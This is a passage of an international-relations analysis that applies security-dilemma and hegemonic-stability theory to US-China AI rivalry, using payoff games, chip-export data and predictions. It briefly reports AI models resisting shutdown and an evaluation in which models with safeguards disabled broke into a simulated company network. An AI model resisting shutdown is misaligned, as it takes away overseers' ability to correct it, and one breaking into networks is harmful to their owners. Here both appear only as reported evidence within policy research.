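Glaser's later essay, *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (2003), put uncertainty about motives at the centre of the theory. If states that wanted only security knew this about each other, they would have no reason to race. A state can therefore gain by using restraint or an international institution to show that its aims are limited. Glaser gives institutions no power of their own, but thinks a state that fails to build a useful one makes itself less safe. He also set out what the dispute among realists meant for policy toward China, long before the American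 chip controls of 2022. Offensive realists wanted to slow China's economic growth, while defensive realists recommended limits on American missile defence and on combining American and Japanese high technology.

Mearsheimer (2019) objects that Glaser's theory prescribes what states should do but does not explain what they actually do. If two governments race when they would have been wiser to hold back, Glaser can say that they made a mistake. This reply is a fair defence of the advice, but it makes the theory hard to test. To predict behaviour, one must also assume that leaders see their situation roughly as it is and act accordingly.

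### The four worlds

Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on two variables, one of which is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. In practice, the balance depends on whether a dollar of defence can offset more than a dollar of attacking forces, and whether it is better to strike first or to absorb an attack.

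Whether an arms race escalates depends on the cost of defence relative to offence. If 50 cents of defence can cancel a dollar of attacking forces, a state can answer its rival's extra $100 million with $50 million. If that alarms the rival, it needs only $25 million more to respond. The responses shrink until they stop. If cancelling a dollar of offence takes two dollars of defence, each response is larger than the last.

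The other variable is differentiation, meaning whether a rival can tell defensive measures from those that add offensive power. If the rival can, a peaceful state can buy equipment that threatens nobody, and a state that buys offensive equipment reveals that it is not peaceful. Together the two variables define four worlds.

| World | Advantage | Can rivals tell the postures apart? | What Jervis expected | His example |
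|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offence | No | "Doubly dangerous": even peaceful states act like aggressors | Europe before 1914, roughly |
| 2 | Defence | No | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly secure | Most periods of history |
| 3 | Offence | Yes | No dilemma, but attack is possible and build-ups give warning | Missile submarines that the enemy can easily find |
| 4 | Defence | Yes | "Doubly stable" | Missile submarines that the enemy cannot find |

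The submarine examples show why it matters whether offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart. In the 1970s a missile launched from a submarine could destroy a city in retaliation, but it was probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and was of little use for hunting other submarines. Each superpower could therefore build as many as it liked without endangering the other's submarines. Equipment for finding submarines did threaten them, so a state could show its peaceful aims by not buying it.

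Europe before 1914 shows that beliefs matter as much as technology. Trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, but statesmen remembered Bismarck's short, decisive wars and thought that whoever moved first would win. They therefore behaved as if they lived in the first of Jervis's four worlds, although he argued that they would have lived in the fourth if they had understood their weapons.

### Where AI falls

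AI does not take territory, so a theorist has to decide what counts as an attack. The answer depends on whether the theorist is studying threats to a state's survival or the constant spying and sabotage between states.

Defence probably still has the advantage when a state's survival is at stake. As Fearon argued in the collection on the AGI race, even very advanced AI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. A state that falls behind could lose a great deal but would survive, so its position is closer to Britain's than to Austria's in Jervis's account.

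Recent evidence mostly suggests that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. In December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The network had no deliberate weak point. In April a model had only just managed to break into a small, badly defended network. The December test somewhat overstated the attacker's advantage, because the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But eight months is very little time for governments to rebuild their defences. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) gives a general reason to expect attackers to have an edge. Exploiting a weakness takes less planning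 and coordination than defending a whole system, and defenders have to keep adapting as threats change.

Corsi and colleagues add that the balance can differ from one field to another, and part of cyberspace is shifting toward defence. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing faults it had found. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one small operating system. If a proof rules out a type of flaw, an attacker gains nothing by spending more money looking for it. In Jervis's terms, automating proofs makes defence cheaper. But the proofs cover only properties that someone has written down, and much of the world runs on old software that has no such proofs. Offence has the advantage in late 2026, and defence could overtake it first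 in software whose owners keep it up to date.

The bigger obstacle is that offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart. The same model can find software flaws to repair or to exploit, and the same chips can train a model for hospitals or intelligence agencies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, Meserole (2018) pointed out that strategists are uncertain both about how a rival will use AI and about how powerful it will become. Either uncertainty is enough to make a cautious government assume the worst.

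In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control is hardest when inspectors cannot tell military from civilian uses and when the technology is deeply embedded in the economy. AI in general has both problems, so Katzke and Futerman do not expect a treaty to cover it. They make an exception for a project to build superintelligence, because they expect it to need the largest data centres and to play no part in the economy until it is finished.

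That exception looks weaker in 2026. Companies now build their largest data centres to train and run models that they sell to the public, and a superintelligence project might start as a commercial training run. Katzke and Futerman themselves warn that the distinction could fail if developers learn to train such systems across many sites or with much less computing power.

Specific safety measures are much easier to recognise as defensive. A rival loses nothing when a government keeps humans in charge of nuclear launches, reports a serious failure, or publishes a correctness proof or a patch for software that everyone uses. Technical safety research is a mixed case because a method that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better weapon.

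Frontier AI development falls between Jervis's first and second worlds. Rivals cannot tell peaceful projects from aggressive ones and attackers have the advantage in daily competition, but nuclear weapons limit how much either side can lose. Some safety measures already belong in the third world, where rivals can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Whatever the merits of Fearon's argument, leaders who share Aschenbrenner's belief in a short, decisive lead will act as if they lived in the first world, as the statesmen of 1914 did.

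### How much trust is enough

Suppose two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race, without knowing the other's choice. A state's payoff is 4 if both restrain, 3 if it races while the other restrains, 2 if both race, and 0 if it restrains while the other races. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff only if a state believes the other is more than two-thirds likely to restrain.

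Let p be the probability that the rival restrains itself. Restraint is worth 4 if the rival also restrains itself and 0 if the rival races, so its expected value is 4p. Racing is worth 3 if the rival restrains itself and 2 if the rival races, so its expected value is 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is better when 4p > 2 + p, which means p must exceed 2/3.

This condition is hard to meet for states that distrust each other. If each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will hold back, both race, although both would prefer joint restraint. Each also has to guess what the other expects it to do, so a rumour of cheating can be as damaging as actual cheating.

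The threshold falls if a state can limit its losses when the rival cheats. If the payoff for restraint alone rises from 0 to 1, restraint is worth 1 + 3p, so p has to exceed only 1/2. This is a numerical version of Jervis's point about vulnerability. A government could limit its losses by keeping research teams and spare computing power ready to resume work, or by detecting cheating early. The threshold also falls to 1/2 if the payoff for restraint alone stays at 0 but the payoff when both race drops from 2 to 1.

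If racing alone is worth 5, no amount of trust makes restraint the better choice. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p and restraint 4p, so restraint would be better only if p were greater than 2, which is impossible for a probability. Each state would race even if it were certain that the other would not, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The dispute between optimists and pessimists can therefore depend entirely on whether leaders think winning alone is better than neither side racing.

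Katzke and Futerman think it is worse because racing to superintelligence risks attack by a rival, loss of control and the concentration of power at home. Secrecy does not solve the problem, because if spies can steal the work, the rival keeps pace, and if they cannot, the rival has more reason to use force.

Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states show restraint, 1 each if both race, and 2 and 0 if only one races. If the racer gets the 2, as a trust dilemma requires, the threshold is only 1/9. They conclude that checks on compliance could be far from perfect and still work, but this depends on the payoffs they chose. If joint restraint is worth only a little more than racing alone, the threshold is many times higher.

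Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same recommendation more gradually. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which joint restraint is worth 3, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. They then lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, because speed adds to several risks, including preventive war, misuse and loss of control. Speed also leaves less time for safety research, since doubling the pace of development halves the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

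Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a lead may not bring domination. If power grows in many small steps, a state may have to be far ahead to dominate, and a rival that steals models or sabotages data centres can stop it from getting that far ahead. Racing is then no longer better against every choice the rival might make.

With these payoffs, though, racing is still never worse than restraint. The two are equally good if the rival is certain to hold back, and racing is better if there is any doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, but that order is enough to produce this result. To avoid it, they need their further claim that a state's own choice affects its rival's. Suppose the rival would hold back with a chance of 70% if the first state did so and 20% if it raced. Restraint is then worth 2.1 and racing 1.4. They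 also expect cooperation to bring added benefits, such as joint safety research. If those raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 4, restraint is better whenever the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back, whatever the first state does.

| Case | Joint restraint | Racing alone | Both race | Restraint alone | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraint exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
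| Basic trust dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| A cheated state can recover | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Winning alone is the best result | 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | No level is enough |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, before gains from cooperation | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | No level is enough; the choices tie at certainty |

One state's influence on the other can also do harm, because talk of a race can start one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, since governments were investing little in frontier systems, talent still moved between countries and many leading models were open to download. Government spending is a weak test when companies do most of the building. Their claim that no actor is certain to race regardless of what the others do is more convincing.

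### Laggards, leaders and safer technology

Unlike the single-round games above, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary working paper on international races for risky technologies, models a contest that continues until a state wins or causes a disaster. Two states learn about a new technology over time, partly by luck. In each round, each state decides whether to use the technology and, if so, how powerful a version to use. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits can learn to use the same version more safely.

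The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and a disaster gives both −1, where e is enmity, or how much each state minds the other's victory. Higher enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged.

A state that is far behind, or that does not much mind losing, waits. A state close behind a rival it hates cuts corners, because a reckless attempt is its best chance of winning, so the risk of disaster falls if it catches up. China's lag of six to eight months in AI models looks like this second position. Export controls that slow China without taking it out of the contest could therefore make it more willing to gamble, though this is an inference from a simple theoretical model and the size of the effect is unknown.

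Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a contest more dangerous. In one of their numerical examples, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20% each time a state uses it, both states can settle on more cautious behaviour. If research brings the risk below about 17%, both always use the most powerful version they have, and the overall risk can rise. Once a technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the total risk, and this point comes sooner when enmity is high. Safety research shared between rivals is therefore useful, but it may need to be paired with an agreement on restraint.

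### Do leaders believe that AI threatens its maker?

All three arguments depend on leaders thinking that a badly controlled AI would harm the state that built it. Stafford and colleagues express this condition as e < 1, which means that losing the contest is better than a shared disaster. Their example is two leaders who would each rather live under the other's dominance than see both countries destroyed.

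Katzke and Futerman show how easily the condition can fail to produce restraint. In their example, American leaders think that if they build a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance they will lose control of it. If they don't, they think there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which they consider equally bad. They build it because that carries the lower risk.

The example implies that leaders who think like this hold back only if they believe the rival is less likely to build the system than they would be to lose control of it themselves. An agreement that cut the chance of the rival building it from 20% to 5% would change their decision. But leaders who put the risk of losing control at 1% would have to be more than 99% sure that the rival was not building the system, and no realistic inspection could make them that sure. Restraint therefore depends on how large leaders think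 the danger is, not just on whether they admit it exists.

History only moderately supports the optimists. Stafford and colleagues recall that in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His calculations were wrong, though some worry lasted until the first test in July 1945. The project continued, partly for fear of a German bomb. But Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so a rival's progress cannot be the whole explanation. A few years later, Jervis reports, some American advisers opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb because they thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead. The programme's supporters, who thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe, won the argument.

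The evidence about AI is mixed too. Both governments have said that advanced AI could be dangerous, and Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But the American AI plan of 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and Dodge and Hochberg describe models resisting shutdown and still conclude that the United States should go faster. Any government can easily say it is concerned, so it would give better evidence if it delayed a valuable system or paid for tests that could embarrass it.

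Even leaders who believe the danger is real may not pass their caution on to their subordinates. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) gives the example of the V-22, an American military aircraft. Under time pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre expects the same pressure in military AI and calls the result a race to the bottom on safety.

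### "Arms race" or security dilemma?

Scharre nevertheless rejects the phrase "arms race". He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires military spending to grow abnormally fast on both sides, by more than 10% a year instead of the usual 4 or 5%. American defence spending on AI research was about $5 billion in 2020, or 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. That figure is old, and most of the money now at stake is private, which the definition leaves out. His stronger arguments are that AI is a general technology like electricity, and that talk of an arms race may lead a government to skip tests in order to win.

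He prefers the term "security dilemma", and his clearest example is the speed of war. If one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its rivals have to follow, and all of them end up with less control. Stock exchanges faced a similar problem when automated trading caused sudden crashes. Regulators responded by automatically halting trading when prices moved too fast, but no regulator has the authority to impose a similar halt on states.

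Writers in China also use the term. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2025) applies Herz's account to the United States and China. Xiao argues that no binding treaty covers AI, each side suspects the other, and measures each calls protective have left neither more secure. Xiao recommends that the two governments keep official channels open in a crisis, define which subjects are sensitive and stop adding to them, and cooperate on less sensitive ones such as safety principles and good practice.

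This is useful common ground because American and Chinese experts can both accept it without admitting guilt. But Xiao's examples of provocation are mainly American: export controls, investment screening and technology alliances. Xiao also reports the Chinese view that Washington wants to preserve its hegemony. If that were Washington's aim, the problem would not be a pure security dilemma, because reassurance helps only when both sides want security more than dominance. Many in Washington suspect Beijing of seeking dominance. Neither government can prove its motives, which is the difficulty Glaser identified.

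In 2018, Meserole preferred controls on selected hardware combined with regular exchanges of information. He thought full cooperation required too much trust, while complete separation would be expensive and leave each side knowing less about the other. The exchanges were meant to calm the rivalry, so controls alone would leave out that part of his plan.

### What security-dilemma theorists should predict

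These predictions assume that Washington and Beijing distrust each other, that they can recognise some safety measures as harmless, and that their leaders take loss of control at least somewhat seriously. Steps again refer to the five-step scale.

On chip exports:

1. American officials describe controls as protection, Chinese officials treat them as an attack, and each round leads to countermeasures that make the United States feel less safe. Balance-of-power realists expect much the same. The difference should show in the strength of the response. Narrow controls with a stated limit should provoke less than broad, open-ended ones, even when they cost China similar amounts of compute.

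2. Washington becomes willing to ease some controls in return for limits that bind both sides, and Beijing becomes willing to discuss them, once both conclude that the contest is making them less secure. If neither ever considers such an exchange, the theory loses support.

On US-China talks:

3. The two governments begin with measures that a rival can easily recognise as harmless, such as human control of nuclear launches (step 3) and notice of incidents (step 2). They go further only after each has seen the other keep its word.

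4. Talks stall after a move that one side reads as hostile and recover after a costly gesture of reassurance. If they instead follow changes in the balance of compute or the gap between models, balance-of-power realists have the better explanation.

5. Testing open to the rival (step 4) becomes possible in narrow areas where testers can confirm that a model is safe without learning how to copy it or attack its owner.

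6. Limits on development (step 5) require both leaderships to think the danger of losing control is large, and each to be able to catch up if the other cheats. A serious accident that frightened both capitals would be the best natural test. Security-dilemma theorists should expect mutual limits to follow. If both governments sped up instead, that would count heavily against them.

On AI summits:

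7. The United States and China both sign texts on recognisable safety measures, and accept some cost to carry them out. Their support weakens when either government presents AI as a contest for dominance, even if the text itself demands no more than before.

Across all three records, the most damaging result would be if two governments that both say they fear losing control of AI refused for a long time to accept a measure that binds both sides, is plainly defensive and is easy to check.

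## Hegemonic stability and the need for a leading state

The games in the previous section have two players of similar strength, and neither can force the other to do anything. Hegemonic stability theorists drop that assumption. They noticed that the world economy was most open when one state was far ahead of the rest, and concluded that shared rules need a leader.

### The case for one leader

In *The World in Depression* (1973), the American economic historian Charles Kindleberger drew on the Great Depression to argue that a world economy in trouble needs a country that keeps its market open to goods nobody else will buy, goes on lending abroad when others stop, and rescues banks in a panic. Britain had played that part before 1914 but could no longer afford to by 1929, and the United States could afford to but refused. Kindleberger's main conclusion was that "for the world economy to be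 stabilized, there has to be one stabilizer" (quoted in a review for the Independent Institute, an American think tank). Eichengreen's *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis* (1996) calls him the father of the theory.

Kindleberger's argument rests on the idea of a public good, which nobody can be stopped from using and which one user does not use up for the next. Every state would like to enjoy such a good while others pay, which economists call free-riding, but if they all wait, nobody supplies it. In 1965 the American economist Mancur Olson described an exception, which he called a privileged group. In such a group, one member gains more from the good than the whole cost of supplying it, so that member will pay even if everyone else free-rides. Hausken and Plümper (1996), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, recount how Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied similar reasoning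 to alliances, where the largest member tends to pay more than its share.

Kindleberger's leader resembles a public-spirited banker. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, gave the argument a realist form by asking what a dominant state gains from open trade. Its income rises, and because it depends on trade less than its partners do, it can threaten to cut them off while risking little itself. It can attract other states by opening its large home market, or punish them by withholding aid and undercutting their exporters in other markets. It can also use force against weak states, though Krasner thought this an inefficient way to change economic policy.

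Krasner tested the argument on six periods of trade history, and it explained three of them: the opening of trade under a rising Britain from 1820 to 1879, the partial closing as Britain declined between 1880 and 1900, and the opening under the United States from 1945 to 1960. It did not explain why trade grew from 1900 to 1913 while Britain was declining, why the United States raised tariffs between the wars when it was already the largest economy, or why trade stayed fairly open after 1960 as the American lead shrank.

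Robert Gilpin extended the argument from trade to international order as a whole. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), he described a dominant state, usually the victor of a great war, that sets rules to suit itself. Other states comply because they fear its power and gain some security and profit from the order. But the cost of defending the order grows, and the leader's technology and methods spread to its rivals. Eventually the rules no longer match the distribution of power, and in the past a major war has usually decided who would write the new ones. In *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987), Gilpin calls the years from 1914 to 1944 an interregnum between British and American leadership.

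The argument applies fairly easily to AI safety rules. An international body that tests dangerous models needs inspectors and laboratories, and somebody has to pay for them before anyone benefits. States that lose business may demand compensation, and states that cheat must expect punishment. A dominant state can start alone and let the others join, whereas states of equal power must bargain over all of this, and each can hold out for better terms.

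### Benevolent and coercive leaders

In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, Snidal (1985) pointed out that the theory's supporters were using one name for two theories. In the benevolent version, the leader bears the burden because its own gains make that worthwhile, and small states do best because they contribute nothing. In the coercive version, the leader uses its strength to make others comply and contribute.

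In practice, hegemons have both made concessions to other states and coerced them. After 1945 the United States tolerated the European Common Market and Japanese import restrictions, although both hurt American exporters, because it wanted those countries on its side against the Soviet Union. It also used its economic leverage to make Britain give up the preferential tariffs of its empire. In the nineteenth century, Britain opened its own grain market to foreign farmers and forced India to open its markets.

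The benevolent and coercive versions of the theory predict different kinds of decline. When a benevolent leader weakens, its followers lose the benefits it provided, whereas the followers of a weakening coercive leader stop obeying it, and some of them may be better off. A regime that rests on threats is therefore most fragile where a follower finds another supplier of whatever the leader threatens to withhold.

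### When two states can replace one

Snidal's main objection was that both versions assume the weaker states cannot organise themselves. Suppose a safety regime is worth 100 to the world and costs 40 to run. A state that receives 50 of the benefit will pay for it alone, since it gains 10. If its share falls to 35, it would lose 5 by doing so, so it won't pay alone. Kindleberger would then expect the regime to disappear.

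But suppose another state receives 30. Together the two receive 65, which leaves them 25 ahead after paying the 40. Neither would pay the 40 alone, so neither can leave the whole cost to the other, but each still wants the other to pay more. The larger state gains if it pays less than 35, and the smaller if it pays less than 30, so the larger state's contribution could be anything between 10 and 35. All other states together receive the remaining 35 without paying.

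Snidal also concluded that a hegemon's decline can leave the world better off. To extend the example, suppose a stricter regime is worth 140 and costs 64, and each state receives the same percentage of the benefit as before.

| Who pays | Net gain to payers from the basic regime | Net gain to payers from the stricter regime | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state with 50% of the benefit | 10 | 6 | Basic |
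| One state with 35% | −5 | −15 | Nothing |
| Two states with 35% and 30% | 25 | 27 | Stricter |

The hegemon prefers the basic regime because it would bear all the extra cost of the stricter one and get only half the extra benefit. The pair takes 65% of the extra benefit into account, so it chooses the stricter regime, which is worth 16 more to the world after costs.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a hegemon's decline, but found his proof unsound and offered a different model. Hausken and Plümper added that joint leadership has several stable forms, which differ in which states contribute. Leaders who all want the regime can therefore still disagree over which of them should contribute.

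Snidal's small group works best among allies. The United States and China are the obvious pair in AI, but their rivalry makes the bargain much harder. If both care about relative gains with k = 3, the high sensitivity used in the section on the balance of power, each refuses any split that leaves the other noticeably further ahead. The larger state's contribution then has to fall between about 20.7 and 24.3, instead of anywhere between 10 and 35. A deal is still possible, but the range is only a seventh as wide, and a small disagreement about how much each side benefits would be enough to prevent agreement.

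### Rules that outlast their maker

Krasner had no good explanation for why trade stayed open after 1960. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane proposed that regimes, his word for the rules, norms and procedures that states share in some field, are easier to maintain than to create. Governments have already done the work of negotiating them and can use them to predict what other governments will do. A state that abandons them damages its reputation and has to bargain again. States may therefore keep rules that they could no longer agree on if they were negotiating from scratch.

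Keohane agreed that American power had helped create the postwar economic rules, and he defined cooperation in a way that realists could accept. In his definition, cooperation requires governments with conflicting policies to adjust them to one another. He used the term harmony for cases where governments' interests already align and no adjustment is needed. A hegemon that pressures its allies into a common policy is therefore organising cooperation.

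History gives him some support. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* describes how a group of great powers, the later G7, took over the stabilising role from the United States in the mid-1970s. But this evidence is weaker than it seemed at the time, because the debate assumed that American hegemony was ending. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, notes that scholars later thought the decline had been overstated. If American hegemony did not end, the survival of its rules shows little about what happens after a hegemon.

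Keohane's argument explains why existing rules last, but governments have not yet created binding rules on frontier AI. If the American lead shrinks before they do, there will be no binding rules to maintain. A government that expects its lead to shrink therefore has a reason to write rules early, while it can still shape them.

### Is the United States a hegemon in AI?

Krasner divided the leading state's value on each measure by the second-ranked state's, and the same calculation gives a rough answer for AI.

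| Leader | Measure | Leader's value divided by the next state's |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1880 | Share of world trade | 2.2 |
| United States, 1928 | Share of world trade | 1.3 |
| United States, 1950 | Size of economy | 3.2 |
| United States, early 1950s | Foreign investment flows | 7.4 |
| United States, since 2022 | AI compute acquired | About 7 |
| United States, 2026 | Performance of best AI model | Close to 1 |

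The American lead over China in compute is as large as almost any lead in Krasner's tables, but no state is a hegemon in model quality.

Compute is a better guide than models to influence over third countries, because a hegemon needs something that others want and cannot easily get elsewhere. The United States can offer or withhold the best chips, much as Britain offered access to its grain market. It can't do the same with models, since any government can download a Chinese open-weight model that is some months behind the best American ones. But the American position in chips also depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, so American officials press allies to join their export controls.

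The United States has much less influence over China. Krasner found a similar limit in the nineteenth century. The American economy was larger than Britain's by 1860, and Britain was too weak to entice or compel the United States to lower its tariffs. After 1945, the Soviet bloc stayed outside the American trading system. In both cases, openness spread only to states the hegemon could influence.

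The same thing happened with nuclear technology, a field closer to AI. In 1946, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working, and tested its own bomb three years later. Washington did better with states that needed its help. From the 1950s, it offered reactors and fuel to countries that promised to use them peacefully and accepted inspection. A hegemon in chips could make a similar offer to dozens of governments, but China has less reason to accept because it builds its own chips and models.

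AI also gives a hegemon a motive to close its market. Krasner warned that openness helps a large state's growth only while it keeps its technological lead, because open trade gives competitors the knowledge to catch up. Gilpin likewise thought the spread of technology undermined every hegemon. A United States that acts on this reasoning will sell its best AI products selectively and will drive buyers towards other suppliers.

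### Would a leader supply safety?

If safety is a public good that the United States values highly, supporters of the benevolent version of the theory should expect the United States to provide it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to applying this reasoning to AI. It suggests that great powers may form a privileged group and set safety standards that serve their own interests and protect their technological advantages, but also benefit everyone else. It adds that powers acting separately may intensify the race, which would offset part of the benefit.

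Blomquist and colleagues distinguish a low risk of catastrophe, which benefits everyone, from the tools that produce it. Some of these tools also make models more capable, which gives governments a reason to keep them secret, and others need scarce experts or compute. Such tools are closer to club goods, which members can share without using them up but can withhold from outsiders, as they can with a satellite network. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* reviewed a similar objection to hegemonic stability theory in trade, where states can easily shut out particular partners.

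AI tools that can be withheld from other states weaken the benevolent version of hegemonic stability theory, but they give a coercive leader a reward to offer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI (2025)* proposes a partnership of governments and companies, led by the United States and limited to its allies, that would train frontier models. National regulation, an international AI agency and an agreement to track chips would accompany it. Membership in the partnership would be valuable, so the leader could attach conditions to it. The paper acknowledges that governments will not reach such a system in a single step.

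Economists distinguish public goods that depend on the best single effort from those that depend on the weakest, and this distinction matters more than who can be excluded. Safety research is mostly the first kind, like a cure that one laboratory can find for everyone, and a rich leader could supply it alone. Restraint is the second kind, like a dyke along a shared coast that lets the sea in at its lowest point, so a pause by the United States alone would only delay frontier AI development.

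Free-riding by small states does little harm because they can't build frontier systems, whereas free-riding by China could defeat the purpose of limiting frontier AI development. A hegemon can pay for research, testing and help for poorer states, but to limit development it has to persuade or compel every state that can reach the frontier.

### Able to lead, unwilling to lead

Early hegemonic stability theory predicts a state's behavior from its capacity alone, holding that a state that is dominant enough will build an international order because it benefits from doing so. The standard counterexample is the United States between the wars, which raised tariffs in 1922 and 1930 and took little responsibility for the international monetary system until the mid-1930s. Krasner doubted that it was yet strong enough to open the trading system, since its share of world trade was only 26% above the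 next state's, but he found that it hardly tried. He thought earlier policies had strengthened domestic groups that stood in the way.

To save the argument, theorists have to treat a state's willingness to lead as a condition separate from its power. Keohane did so when he noted that the United States of the 1980s had become less willing to define its interests in ways that suited Europe and Japan. This change makes the theory more accurate, but it predicts less, because the distribution of power is no longer enough to determine whether a leading state will lead.

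In 2026 the United States has the capacity to lead, at least in compute, but its willingness depends on the subject. It is actively organising other countries around supply chains. At a Washington summit in June, it promoted a partnership called Pax Silica and a declaration that favours growth over restrictions on AI. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports $50 million in American aid and more than twenty supporting countries. In November, the United States, India and eight other states signed a declaration on protecting supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

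These agreements serve the leader's security and industry, and they don't limit anyone's AI for safety reasons. They also involve little money compared with the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Europe after 1945 and cost about $13 billion at the time.

The United States has mostly declined to lead on AI safety, including at international summits. Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, sees a basic misalignment among the main players, in that countries pursuing growth reject regulation and rivals do not trust each other's promises on military AI. It thinks rapid progress may have to wait until the consequences of inaction become too severe. The United States likewise took up its postwar leadership role only after a depression and a world war.

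*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* argues that the United States should concentrate on domestic rules, because a country with rules that demonstrably work will be best placed when a chance for international agreement comes. It also expects private bodies to work across borders more easily than governments. Putting domestic rules first is reasonable, but the argument assumes that the chance will come while the United States still has the leverage to use it.

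### Whose rules would China accept?

A leader also needs followers, and the state that is catching up is the hardest to win over. The political scientist A. F. K. Organski built power-transition theory around this problem in *World Politics* (1958). He described a pyramid of states in which most accept the rules of the dominant power at the top. He argued that war is most likely when a large state that dislikes those rules becomes about as strong as the leader. In later work with Jacek Kugler, he counted a challenger as an equal once its economy reached 80% of the leader's size. Balance-of-power realists, by contrast, usually think equality makes states cautious.

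Whether a rising state comes into conflict with the leading one depends largely on whether it is satisfied with the existing order. The United States overtook Britain without a war between them and took over much of the order Britain had built. Organski expected trouble from states that grew strong after others had written the rules and divided the benefits. On this view, a rising China would try to rewrite American rules on AI or write its own.

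China has now begun to do so. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi Jinping described the organization as an answer to the call of the Global South. The founding agreement commits members to the UN Charter and to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". That wording belongs on the first step of the five-step scale. The reference to the UN suggests that Beijing wants a larger role in the existing order more than it wants to overthrow it.

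Washington responded as a coercive leader would. Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) describes a draft letter in which the United States tells 35 countries that they cannot also join China's framework. Kazakhstan is one of the states with ties to both sides. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica, and its president praised China's leadership at the Shanghai launch.

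Such states have some power as long as two leaders compete for them. *Brokerage in the Black Box (2026)* calls them technological swing states and argues that they can use the opacity of AI systems to influence how others govern those systems, although staying unaligned is becoming harder. A leader that forces them to choose may gain members but lose some of the goodwill that benevolent leadership depends on.

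Joseph Nye, an American political scientist, worried about the opposite danger and coined the term "Kindleberger trap" for a world in which the old leader stops supplying public goods and the rising state does not take over. Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) describes such a vacuum in the world economy, alongside conflict between the major powers. *Competing powers and global leadership in the 21st century* (2025) gives a more hopeful account of the United States and China as "dual hegemons", with China supplying public goods in trade and the United States in security. A similar division is conceivable in AI, with one state paying for access in poor countries and the other for safety testing. It would not produce limits on development, because both states would have to supply those together.

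### What hegemonic stability theorists should predict

These predictions start from the assumption that the United States is dominant in compute and nearly level with China in models. Each prediction includes any differences between the early theory, based on capacity, and the later one, which adds willingness.

On chip exports:

1. The United States uses chips to make third countries accept its rules, including rules on safety. Buyers have to secure their data centres, report dangerous uses or allow inspection. If the conditions serve only to keep chips from China, the balance of power explains them better.

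2. Countries comply as long as they have no good alternative to American chips. Compliance weakens as Huawei or another supplier improves. If buyers keep the rules after they could do without American chips, Keohane's argument gains support.

On US-China talks:

3. China does not accept safety rules that Washington has written alone, and asks for an equal part in drafting them. Its demands grow as its models and chips improve. If it accepted American terms while its position was improving, power-transition theorists would have to explain why.

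4. A binding agreement whose costs the two states share would support Snidal against Kindleberger. Negotiators should then argue mainly about who pays and who gains, having already agreed that the regime is worthwhile.

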